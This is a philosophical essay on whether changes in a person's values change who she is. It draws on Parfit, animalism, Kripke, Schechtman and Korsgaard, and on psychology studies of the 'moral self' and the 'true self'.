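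The condition about causes matters more for Beth, whom the dean's brainwashers made as devoted to work as Ann. Parfit distinguishes three versions of his criterion. The narrow version requires continuity to have its normal cause. It treats a radical change of character as compatible with continuity if the person brings it about deliberately, or if it comes from growing older or from a natural response to experience, but not if the change is unwanted and produced by tampering with the brain. Beth's character would therefore not be continuous, though her memories and skills would be. The wide version accepts any reliable cause, and the widest accepts any cause. Parfit prefers the two wider versions. Mele's historical condition on ownership resembles the narrow version, so someone could accept Mele's view of Beth's values and still agree with Parfit that Beth herself survived the night.

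Parfit thinks that connectedness and continuity together are what matters in survival, not identity, and he gives reasons for caring about connectedness in particular. He could stop loving everyone he now loves without any break in continuity, but he would greatly regret it. He would also regret losing his strongest aims, and he doesn't want a life of constantly shifting concerns. He says he would rather have amnesia than surgery that gave him a quite different and obnoxious character.

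Not every loss of connectedness is bad. Parfit imagines hypnosis that rids him of his untidiness, laziness, fear of flying, addiction to nicotine and all his memories of a wretched life. He would be much less connected to the person who woke up, but better off. He also imagines two people fusing into one. If only socialism and a composer he loved gave his life meaning, fusing with a conservative who hated that composer might be nearly as bad as death, because the two sets of passions would cancel out. A fusion that changed him just as much, but only in ways he welcomed, might be better than ordinary survival. So how bad a change of values is for someone depends on how many connections she loses and on what she thinks of the features she loses and gains.

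This supports part of what Ruth's friends wanted to say. If they loved her for her piety and her loyalty to the town, they have lost much of what they loved, whether or not anyone has died.

It may also explain why they can't settle the argument. Parfit compares persons with clubs. A club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start meeting again under the same name and rules. If the original rules don't cover revivals, there is no answer to whether this is the same club, even when we know all the facts. He thinks questions about personal identity can be empty in the same way. Moore and Gottlieb summarise his main argument for this, which uses a series of imaginary operations, each only slightly different from the one before. The operations at the far end change so much that the original person is clearly gone, but nobody can say which operation in the series is the first to end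 that person's existence. Ruth's change is far from the doubtful part of such a series, since she kept her body, her memories and many of her habits.

### The Nineteenth Century Russian

In Parfit's best-known case of changed values, a young Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind.

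"I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her. If he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist, and to see the man who asks for her consent as only his corrupted later self. She promises. In middle age, having lost his ideals, he asks her to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise.

Most people think that someone of sound mind can cancel any promise made to him. Parfit compares a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later order, but then tells them to retreat. They should obey the later order. By contrast, a smoker who has made a friend promise never to give him cigarettes does not release the friend by begging for one, because the craving clouds his judgement. Nothing clouds the Russian's judgement. If his wife still feels bound, Parfit thinks, she must believe that in some sense she made the promise to the young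 man she married, who is no longer there to release her.

The case probably does not show that the landowner is a new person. By Parfit's own criterion, he and the young socialist are the same person, because an unbroken chain of strong psychological connections joins them. The document also depends on this, since it can give away the landowner's estates only if he is the man who signed it. Calling him "corrupted" likewise implies that he is the same man who was once better.

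The young man also cannot make his ideals essential to his existence by announcing that they are. If he said the same about his beard, he would still exist after shaving it off. He is telling his wife what he most wants to remain, which is identity in the sense of how someone defines himself.

Parfit mostly agrees, because he warns against taking talk of successive selves too literally. He compares it to dividing a nation's history into Medieval and Tudor England, which nobody takes to mean that one country replaced another. He also admits that such talk suits only sharp breaks, and that when connectedness declines smoothly we have to talk directly about its degrees. This is awkward for his own example, because the Russian's ideals fade, so there need not have been a particular day on which his wife lost one husband and gained another.

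She may also have reasons to refuse that do not depend on successive selves. The peasants have a great deal at stake, and her husband gave her a share in the decision so that his later wishes would not settle it. We can test how much of our sympathy comes from these reasons by reversing the case. Suppose the young man had been proud of his estates, had called that pride essential to him, and had made his wife promise never to let him part with an acre. In middle age he becomes generous and wants to give the land to the peasants. He has changed as much as in the original case, but I doubt many readers would want her to keep her promise. Parfit could reply that she is bound in both cases but has a better reason to break her word in the second. That is possible, but the original case then gives weaker support to the idea that our sympathy follows connectedness, since we also approve of what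 the young man wanted.

A more modest claim survives, which is that love, loyalty and blame may depend more on connectedness than on identity. Parfit suggests that a couple who cannot tell whether they are still in love may love each other but be in love only with each other's earlier selves. He also imagines a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize who confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. Parfit thinks the man may not deserve to be punished now, even though he did it, and that this partly explains why many countries set time limits on prosecuting all but very serious crimes. People could abuse this idea, but someone who robbed a bank this morning can't blame a past self, and Parfit expects others to see that such a claim is insincere.

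### The organism and where it came from

According to animalism, the view that Eric Olson did most to develop, each of us is a human organism and survives for as long as that organism does. On Wagner's (2022) formulation in *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics*, a person at one time is identical to a person at another if and only if the two are biologically continuous, so psychology is not part of the test. Ruth was once a foetus that valued nothing, and if she ends her life in a permanent coma, she will value nothing again. On this view, she would be the same individual throughout, whatever happened to her faith.

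Olson's main argument starts with the human animal sitting where Ruth is. It has her brain, so it presumably thinks. If Ruth were something other than that animal, there would be two thinkers in her chair, and she could hardly know which one she was. The simpler view is that she is the animal.

Opponents of animalism describe a case in which surgeons move Ruth's cerebrum, the part of the brain that supports memory and thought, into another woman's head, leaving behind a living body with its brainstem. Most people feel that Ruth goes with her cerebrum, along with her memories and values, but animalism implies that she stays behind.

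Wagner thinks this intuition tells us little about real people. The immune system rejects even small amounts of foreign tissue, and work in cognitive science suggests that a mind depends heavily on its body, so a new body would alter the psychology that the surgeons were trying to move. He argues that in real life psychological continuity depends on biological continuity. We formed our concept of a person in a world where the two occur together, so we cannot rely on it in a world where they are separated. In a similar challenge to Parfit, Moore and Gottlieb's *Never forget where you came from* asks why a theory of what is rational should also have to cover teleporters, if the self is a biological reality that holds up through realistic events in a life.

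The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the Russian's case. Wagner accepts thought experiments that respect the facts about actual people, and men do lose their ideals in middle age. He also mentions deep brain stimulation, a treatment for neurodegenerative disease that may significantly alter a patient's psychological make-up, so doctors may have patients whose values change.

According to animalism, that doctor's patient has survived as the same individual, but his family may still wonder whether to respect what he wants now or what he wanted before. Olson allows that such practical concerns may depend on psychological relations even though identity does not. So an animalist can accept everything the Russian's wife feels about the young man she married, except that he no longer exists.

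Another theory connects identity with biology through a person's origin. In lectures from 1970, published as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke argued that a person could not have come from a different sperm and egg. We can imagine Queen Elizabeth II growing up poor, or never becoming queen. But if we imagine a baby with different parents who grows up to look like her and take the throne, Kripke thinks we are imagining somebody else. He also argued that a table could not have been made from a different block of wood, or from ice.

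If Kripke is right, the particular egg and sperm that Ruth came from help to fix which individual she is, but they don't fix which values she has. The same egg and sperm could have produced a girl who grew up beside a chess club and loved different things, and on his view that girl would be Ruth. His claim is about those particular cells, not the genetic information in them. A child from other cells with exactly the same DNA sequence would not be Ruth, although she might well inherit the same caution. So even where genes influence a value, that influence is not what makes a person the individual she is.

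Kripke's principle is about who someone could have been, so it does not explain survival either. Ruth at twenty and Ruth at fifty came from the same egg and sperm, but so did the embryo, and in a sense her corpse will have too. The principle therefore doesn't determine when she stops existing. The right origin also isn't enough to pick out one individual, because identical twins are two people who come from a single fertilised egg.

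The necessity of origin therefore doesn't support Hanson's selection extreme. Ruth owes her existence to a long line of ancestors who reproduced, but it doesn't follow that reproducing is her deepest aim. She may also owe her existence to a cancelled bus that brought her parents together one evening, and nobody would infer from this that she should value cancelled buses.

### Values as part of the self

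Marya Schechtman argues in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996) that philosophers who ask only what makes someone the same person at two times miss much of what people want to know. She separates that question from what she calls the characterisation question, which asks which actions, experiences, values and traits are truly a given person's. She answers that people make themselves persons by understanding their lives as unfolding stories. Such a story is something like the background against which someone makes sense of what happens to her, and she need not put it into words.

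For Ruth's story to count, she must be able to explain roughly why she does what she does, and the story must fit the basic facts that other people can check. A man who sincerely tells Napoleon's life story as his own fails the second condition.

On this view, a change of values does not threaten the self if it makes sense as part of the person's life story. "I sang hymns, I trained as a doctor to please my parents, and at forty I admitted what I had loved all along" is a coherent story. Beth can't yet tell one like it. Any explanation of her devotion to work that leaves out the brainwashers will be false. The account therefore resembles the historical view of ownership. The account's weakness is that people are good at making their past seem to lead up to whatever they have become. Ruth might have told an equally convincing story if she had gone home to practise medicine, with music as the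 youthful distraction.

Schechtman also objects to theories such as Parfit's, in a passage that *Prudence and Perdurance* quotes. If she works for a month and somebody very like her receives the wages, that is no consolation, because "I am only compensated if I get the money." The objection is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks being similar to a later person is enough to justify special concern for her. It supports Ruth's friends who insist that the same woman made the vow and broke it, but it doesn't show that Ruth's values made her that woman.

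Christine Korsgaard gives values an even more central part. In *The Sources of Normativity*, she uses "practical identity" for a description under which someone values herself and finds her life worth living and her actions worth doing. Such descriptions might include being a doctor, a mother or somebody's friend. These identities give people reasons and obligations. If Ruth thinks of herself as a doctor, she can't walk past a man who has collapsed in the street without betraying something she takes herself to be. Korsgaard says that a person who can no longer think of herself under her most important descriptions is, for practical purposes, dead.

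Korsgaard's claim depends heavily on the phrase "for practical purposes". A surgeon who loses her hands may feel that her life is over, but someone must be alive to feel that. Korsgaard is asking what it takes to be an agent with reasons, and she needn't deny that the organism, or the psychological chain, continues.

In 1989 Korsgaard published a separate answer to Parfit about why a person should identify with her own future. A person has one body and can do only one thing at a time, so she has to settle conflicts among her motives whether or not any deep fact unites them. Almost everything worth doing also takes time. Ruth can't be someone who is learning the cello for just one instant. When she chooses to learn it, she already counts on a later Ruth to keep practising, and treats that later Ruth as herself.

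This makes the young Russian look odd, because he expects his later self to be an enemy and arranges in advance to defeat him. A reader of Korsgaard could object that he is predicting what he will value when he ought to be deciding it. But he may know himself well. People who promise themselves they will never change often change anyway, and a man who signs a document while he still cares is arguably taking more responsibility for his future than one who trusts his resolve.

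### Hanson's denial

Hanson argues that values do not define a person at all, because the person existed before taking them up. He wants people to accept this so that they will be willing to ask whether the culture that gave them their values was working properly.

In *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Robin Hanson tells Agnes Callard that people acquire what is in their heads casually. A value might come from a parent or a film, in a moment, without anyone weighing the alternatives. He concludes that people should be ready to swap almost anything in their heads, including their values, for something better. Consistency would be one test. Someone whose choices conflict over time can ask which to keep.

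Callard answers that this test assumes she values consistency. If she asks whether her love of buying dresses is compatible with having room to move in her bedroom, she is holding the wish for space fixed, and the conflict doesn't tell her which of the two to give up. Hanson grants this but says the same is true of beliefs. People always rely on some beliefs while questioning others, and they still find mistakes.

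Callard and Hanson also disagree about what it is to question a value. Callard thinks people test beliefs for truth, but the desires and emotions involved in valuing something are not true or false. She thinks people improve their values mostly by coming to care more fully about something they already value, while other things fade into the background. Hanson gives up the word "doubt" but still thinks people can compare keeping a value with replacing it.

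As a claim about numerical identity, Hanson's denial is very plausible. Animalism implies it, and so in practice does Parfit's criterion, since a person can replace her values over time without breaking the chain of psychological connections. It is less convincing as advice. Ruth existed before she cared about anything, but that doesn't show she could now step outside all her cares and choose a new set, because the newborn Ruth had no view about which values to adopt. Someone might also agree with Hanson that she would survive having her deepest values replaced with average ones, and still say she would rather die. Parfit's view makes sense of that preference, because on his account she would lose much of what matters in survival.

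### What this does to the rival guides

If connectedness is what matters, the claims of Ruth's earlier self seem to weaken as the years pass. Parfit thinks it plausible that weaker connections make a commitment less binding. He adds that someone can easily promise to help you and all your later selves, but it is less clear that she can commit her own later selves, since people can normally bind only themselves.

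Ruth made her vow partly to herself, which complicates her case. If she thinks of the girl of twenty as an earlier self, she may be less bound by the vow, since the girl made it. But the vow was also made to the girl, so Ruth is in the position of the Russian's wife, and the only person who could release her has gone. If she instead accepts that she is the woman who made the vow, she avoids this puzzle and can release herself from whatever she owes to nobody else. She cannot release herself from any promise she made to people in the town, and they have not released her.

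Later selves raise a similar problem. *Prudence and Perdurance* works with the view that a person is spread out in time as a road is in space, with stages as a road has stretches. On that view, Ruth's change of values is no more puzzling than a road that is narrow in one place and wide in another. But the short-lived stages do the deliberating and acting, and they are not identical to one another. The paper gives the example of Jeremy, who at thirteen doesn't care at all what happens to him at eighty-nine. If only identity could give him a reason to care, a stage of Jeremy would have none. The paper argues that desires can provide reasons instead, so that each stage ought to do at least something for the wellbeing of every later one. If that is right, Ruth at forty should care how Ruth at seventy fares, but this doesn't settle whether she should defer to what Ruth at seventy will value.

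An idealised self doesn't have to be a stage of the person's life. A fully informed Ruth will probably never exist, and if animalism is right, a being with a brain the size of a galaxy could hardly be the same organism as Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith can still learn from imagining such a being, because he treats his imaginary selves as advisers, and advice can be good whoever gives it.

But advice of that sort is only evidence. A subjectivist who says that the informed Ruth's reactions make something valuable for the actual Ruth must explain why those reactions count and an equally well-informed stranger's do not. "Because she is Ruth" is a poor reason if identity is not what matters, and on Kripke's view it would apply to any creature that grew from the same egg and sperm, however alien its concerns. Connectedness looks more promising, since an informed Ruth who still had her caution and her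 memories of the choir would have a better claim to speak for the actual Ruth than one who had lost both. But any change that makes the adviser wiser by making her less like Ruth also weakens that claim.

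## What people judge when someone's values change

Psychologists have studied what leads people to call someone a different person, as Ruth's friends do, presumably without applying Parfit's criterion or Olson's. Most of these studies describe someone who has changed and ask participants whether he is still the same person.

### Morals and memories

In the first of five experiments in *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) told 148 Americans about Jim, an accountant whose doctors replace part of his brain after a car crash. Each participant read one of five endings and rated the claim that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when Jim thought and acted as before, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, and 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or all his desires. It was highest, at 4.8, when he had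 lost his conscience and couldn't tell right from wrong or feel for anyone's suffering. Even then, people on average only mildly disagreed that he was still Jim, since the midpoint of the scale was 4.

Two of the other experiments covered many traits. In one, 209 people imagined pills that each removed a single trait, and rated how different a person would be after taking each pill. In the other, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years and rated how much each change in him altered his "true self". Both scales ran from 0 to 100.

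| Kind of trait | Removed by a pill | Changed in an old friend |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Personality | 51.8 | 45.3 |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4 | 31.1 |
| Memory | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Perception | 37.7 | 29.7 |

The pill experiment included several things that Ruth has lost or might lose. Losing religious piety scored 52, losing the wish to be a doctor 36, and no longer enjoying rock music 29. If her friends are typical, giving up prayer made her seem more like a different person to them than giving up medicine did.

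Scores for losing memories varied widely. Losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53, while losing memories of commuting scored 22. Strohminger and Nichols infer that memories matter to the extent that they connect a person with other people.

Feldman and Wong (2025) report a successful replication in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, which also compared morality with ideology and religion. According to *Investigating the Moral Self*, though, people who score higher on a measure of psychopathic traits give morality less extra weight, or none.

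The method may also exaggerate the difference between moral traits and others. Someone who rates dozens of traits on one page will compare them, and musical taste looks trivial next to cruelty. In *The Aesthetic Self*, each participant said how important one part of life was to them, then considered a change in that part alone. Changes in taste in music and art had about as much effect as moral changes. The opening question may have inflated the ratings by reminding people how much they cared. But a musician like Ruth already knows how much she cares about music, and her fellow students might think that losing her love of it would change her more than losing her piety did.

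### Asking the families of patients

Wagner's doubts about brain transplants apply to Jim's case, but not to real patients. For *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) recruited 248 relatives and friends of patients through online support groups. Seventy-six of the patients had frontotemporal dementia, which often makes people dishonest, tactless and cold. Another 114 had Alzheimer's disease, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly destroys control of the muscles.

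The average ratings, from 1 to 5, of how far the patient was "still the same person underneath" were 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. Across all four identity questions combined, the gap between frontotemporal dementia and ALS was about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large, and the gap between the two dementias was just under half a standard deviation. Severity doesn't explain this, because families reported that all three illnesses impaired daily life to a similar degree.

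Strohminger and Nichols then estimated the effect of each symptom while holding the others constant. When moral change was one standard deviation greater, perceived identity change was 0.73 standard deviations greater. The corresponding increase for language problems was 0.15 standard deviations, and memory loss had no measurable effect.

The result for memory is less secure than it sounds. That model measured moral change with fifteen traits but memory loss with a single question, which is more vulnerable to random error. An analysis of the Alzheimer's patients alone used five questions about memory, and the estimate for memory loss rose to 0.28, against 0.52 for moral change. The memory estimate was not statistically significant, but a sample of 114 could easily miss a real effect of that size.

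The same relative also gave both ratings, so some of the influence could run in the opposite direction. A woman who feels she has lost her husband may describe him as less loyal and kind because of that feeling.

### Better and worse

The most famous patient in this literature is Phineas Gage, a mild-mannered railway worker. After an iron rod shot through his skull in 1848, he became impulsive and foul-tempered, and people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". Kevin Tobia pointed out in 2015 that Gage had changed for the worse. He found that people are more willing to say someone is still the same person after an equally large moral change for the better.

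In *Addiction, Identity, Morality*, Earp, Skorburg and colleagues (2019) looked for this asymmetry in judgements about addiction, using six studies with 3,620 Americans in total. In the first, 235 people read about a man who had either become addicted to drugs or recovered, and rated how much he had changed from 0 (the same person) to 100 (a completely different person). The average rating was 74 when he had become addicted and 65 when he had recovered, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. The difference did not appear in the second study. When the researchers repeated the first study with more people, it shrank to about a fifth of a standard deviation and was no longer statistically significant.

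Those stories left out whether the man became morally better or worse. Later stories included this, and the results were clearer. The preregistered fourth study had 1,178 participants and five characters. Characters who took up a recreational drug and deteriorated scored 77, and those who gave it up and improved scored 68. Characters who stopped taking a medicine and deteriorated scored 73, and those who started one and improved scored 64. The scores therefore depended on the direction of the moral change rather than on starting or stopping a drug in itself.

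The asymmetry is about nine points out of a hundred, and all four averages are well above the midpoint. People who improve also strike others as very different, though slightly less so than people who get worse.

This may explain part of the reaction to Parfit's young Russian. If his wife shares his ideals, she will readily feel that her husband has gone when he loses them. She would probably feel this less if he were a proud landowner who became generous.

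### The true self

Earp and colleagues explain the asymmetry by what people believe about the true self, which Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) describe as the "authentic" aspect of a person that makes them who they are. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people think of the true self as morally good. Lee and Feldman (2025) summarise the result in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* by saying that the better a behaviour fits moral values, the more strongly people think it reflects the true self. On this explanation, people see someone who becomes kinder as becoming who he always was.

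Observers rely on their own values when they judge whether a change reflects who someone really is. Suppose Ruth's old congregation and her atheist friends at the conservatoire both hear that she has stopped praying. Even if they agree on every fact about her, the congregation will tend to say that she has lost touch with who she really is, and her friends will tend to say that she has finally become herself.

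Strohminger et al. (2017) review this research and conclude that the pattern is stable across cultures and that people see their own true selves the same way they see other people's. So Ruth would probably judge herself as her friends judge her, by what she now thinks good.

The effect is much larger when researchers ask about the true self directly. In the fourth addiction study, participants also rated how far each character had moved from their true self. Characters who took up a recreational drug and deteriorated scored 81, and those who gave it up and improved scored 27.

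The sixth study compared this explanation with Frankfurt's idea that people own the desires they identify with. Its 636 participants read that a medicine had made Jim either a better or a worse man, and that he either had or had not wanted to change in that way beforehand. They judged him to be further from his true self if he hadn't wanted the change (74 on average) than if he had (59). The moral direction of the change made a bigger difference, with averages of 81 for deterioration and 55 for improvement.

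This doesn't refute Frankfurt, who was not trying to predict how people answer surveys, but it is a reason for caution about the cases that philosophers use against him. In those cases, sweet Sally becomes a killer and nice little Mickey becomes a rascal. Readers who feel that the new values are not really Sally's or Mickey's may be reacting to how bad the values are as well as to the manipulation. If psychologists secretly turned a killer into someone like Sally, readers might be quicker to accept that his kindness was his own.

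### Similar, or the same?

In 1560 two men each claimed before a French court to be Martin Guerre. One had lived under Guerre's name with Guerre's wife for three years, and the other had just come home from war. The court had to decide which man was Guerre, not which was more like the husband his wife remembered.

Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argue that the experiments fail to separate these two questions. In their view, people who say that Jim is not the same person mean that he is no longer similar to how he was, and the phrase is just "a way of saying that there has been significant psychological change". Nobody thinks, for example, that he stopped owing his debts when he lost his conscience.

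The wording of some questions supports them. Earp and colleagues asked people whether "Jim is now pretty different from what he used to be all about", and they acknowledge that this makes sense only if there has been one Jim throughout. They suggest that "same person", like "scientist", has two senses. A woman with a laboratory and many publications is a scientist in the technical sense, but if she ignores evidence, people may say she isn't a true scientist. Similarly, Jim the addict could technically be the same man but not truly be Jim.

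Lithuanian uses *tas pats* for "the same" in the sense of numerical identity and *toks pats* for "the same" in the sense of being alike. When Renatas Berniūnas and Vilius Dranseika made the difference explicit, Lithuanians became more likely to say that someone who had lost his memories was the same person. The study was about memory, but it shows that people's answers can depend on which meaning they have in mind.

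In *The moral self and moral duties*, Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020) asked participants about duties to try to answer the objection that they are thinking only about similarity. People have special duties to a mother or a husband because of who that person is, and a new hair colour doesn't cancel them. They reason that if the objection is right, a loved one's moral change should also leave those duties as they were.

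In one study, 290 participants each thought of someone close to them and read that a mad scientist had swapped that person's brain with a stranger's. Depending on the version, the two patients thought and acted as before, had lost their memories or had lost their consciences. The share of participants who said that neither patient was their loved one was 18% with no psychological change, 32% after loss of memory and 40% after loss of conscience. Participants then learned that both patients were dying and that there was enough medicine for only one. The share who chose to save neither was 7% with no psychological change, 5% after loss of memory and 23% after loss of conscience.

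Everett and colleagues take this as a sign that people were thinking at least partly about identity. But in the case of memory loss, almost a third of participants said that neither patient was their loved one, and hardly any let both die. This suggests that people can believe neither patient is their loved one and still save one. Doubt about identity is also a strange reason to save no one, since a stranger's life is worth saving too. The story may explain the refusals better. The patients without consciences showed no emotion when the scientist threatened to torture the people they used to love, and some participants may have thought these patients dangerous, or better off dead.

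In the second study, which was preregistered, Everett and colleagues asked 288 people which patient they would take home and care for. This time, loss of conscience did not affect judgements of identity. Participants felt less duty to a patient who had changed, and the reduction was the same whether he had lost his conscience or his memories. The researchers say they don't know why the usual effect did not appear.

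Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, gave 1,525 participants a decision closer to the court's. In their stories, an accident split one person into two, and participants had to divide compensation money or settle an inheritance and say who the original person was. Most relied on memory, personality and psychology, and gave some weight to the body and social ties. Many said the original was both successors at once, which can't be numerical identity because the successors are not identical to each other. People apparently don't distinguish identity from similarity even when an inheritance depends on it, so neither Starmans and Bloom nor their critics can say exactly what the answers measure.

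### What the answers can bear on

Even a perfect survey would show only how people judge whether someone is still the same person. If every relative of a dementia patient said that he was gone, an animalist, who thinks a person is a human organism, could still hold that he existed because his body was alive. The survey also wouldn't settle whether his doctors should follow his advance directive.

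Robert Nozick's theory of identity gives such judgements a larger role. As Woike and colleagues explain, he thought that a later person can be you only if nobody else continues you more closely, and that there is no single correct measure of closeness. In his view, how each person weighs memory, character, body and so on helps to determine who they are. Ruth's own weighting of music against piety would therefore matter much more than how the average American weighs them for her.

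The research on the true self may also explain why it seems natural to treat an idealised self as one's real self. Yudkowsky's extrapolation includes what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. When Ruth pictures that version of herself, she gives it the qualities she thinks good, which people tend to place in the true self. She may therefore feel that the wiser and kinder Ruth is the real one, even if the two have little else in common. None of these experiments asked about idealised selves, so this is a guess.

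If the guess is right, Ruth would have this feeling about almost any change she approved of, so it is no evidence that her idealised self has any authority over her actual self. Carlsmith's friend feared that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, and he was not inclined to see that self as the real him. Yet under the theory that worried him, that self would have just as much authority as a saintly one, provided the right procedure produced it.
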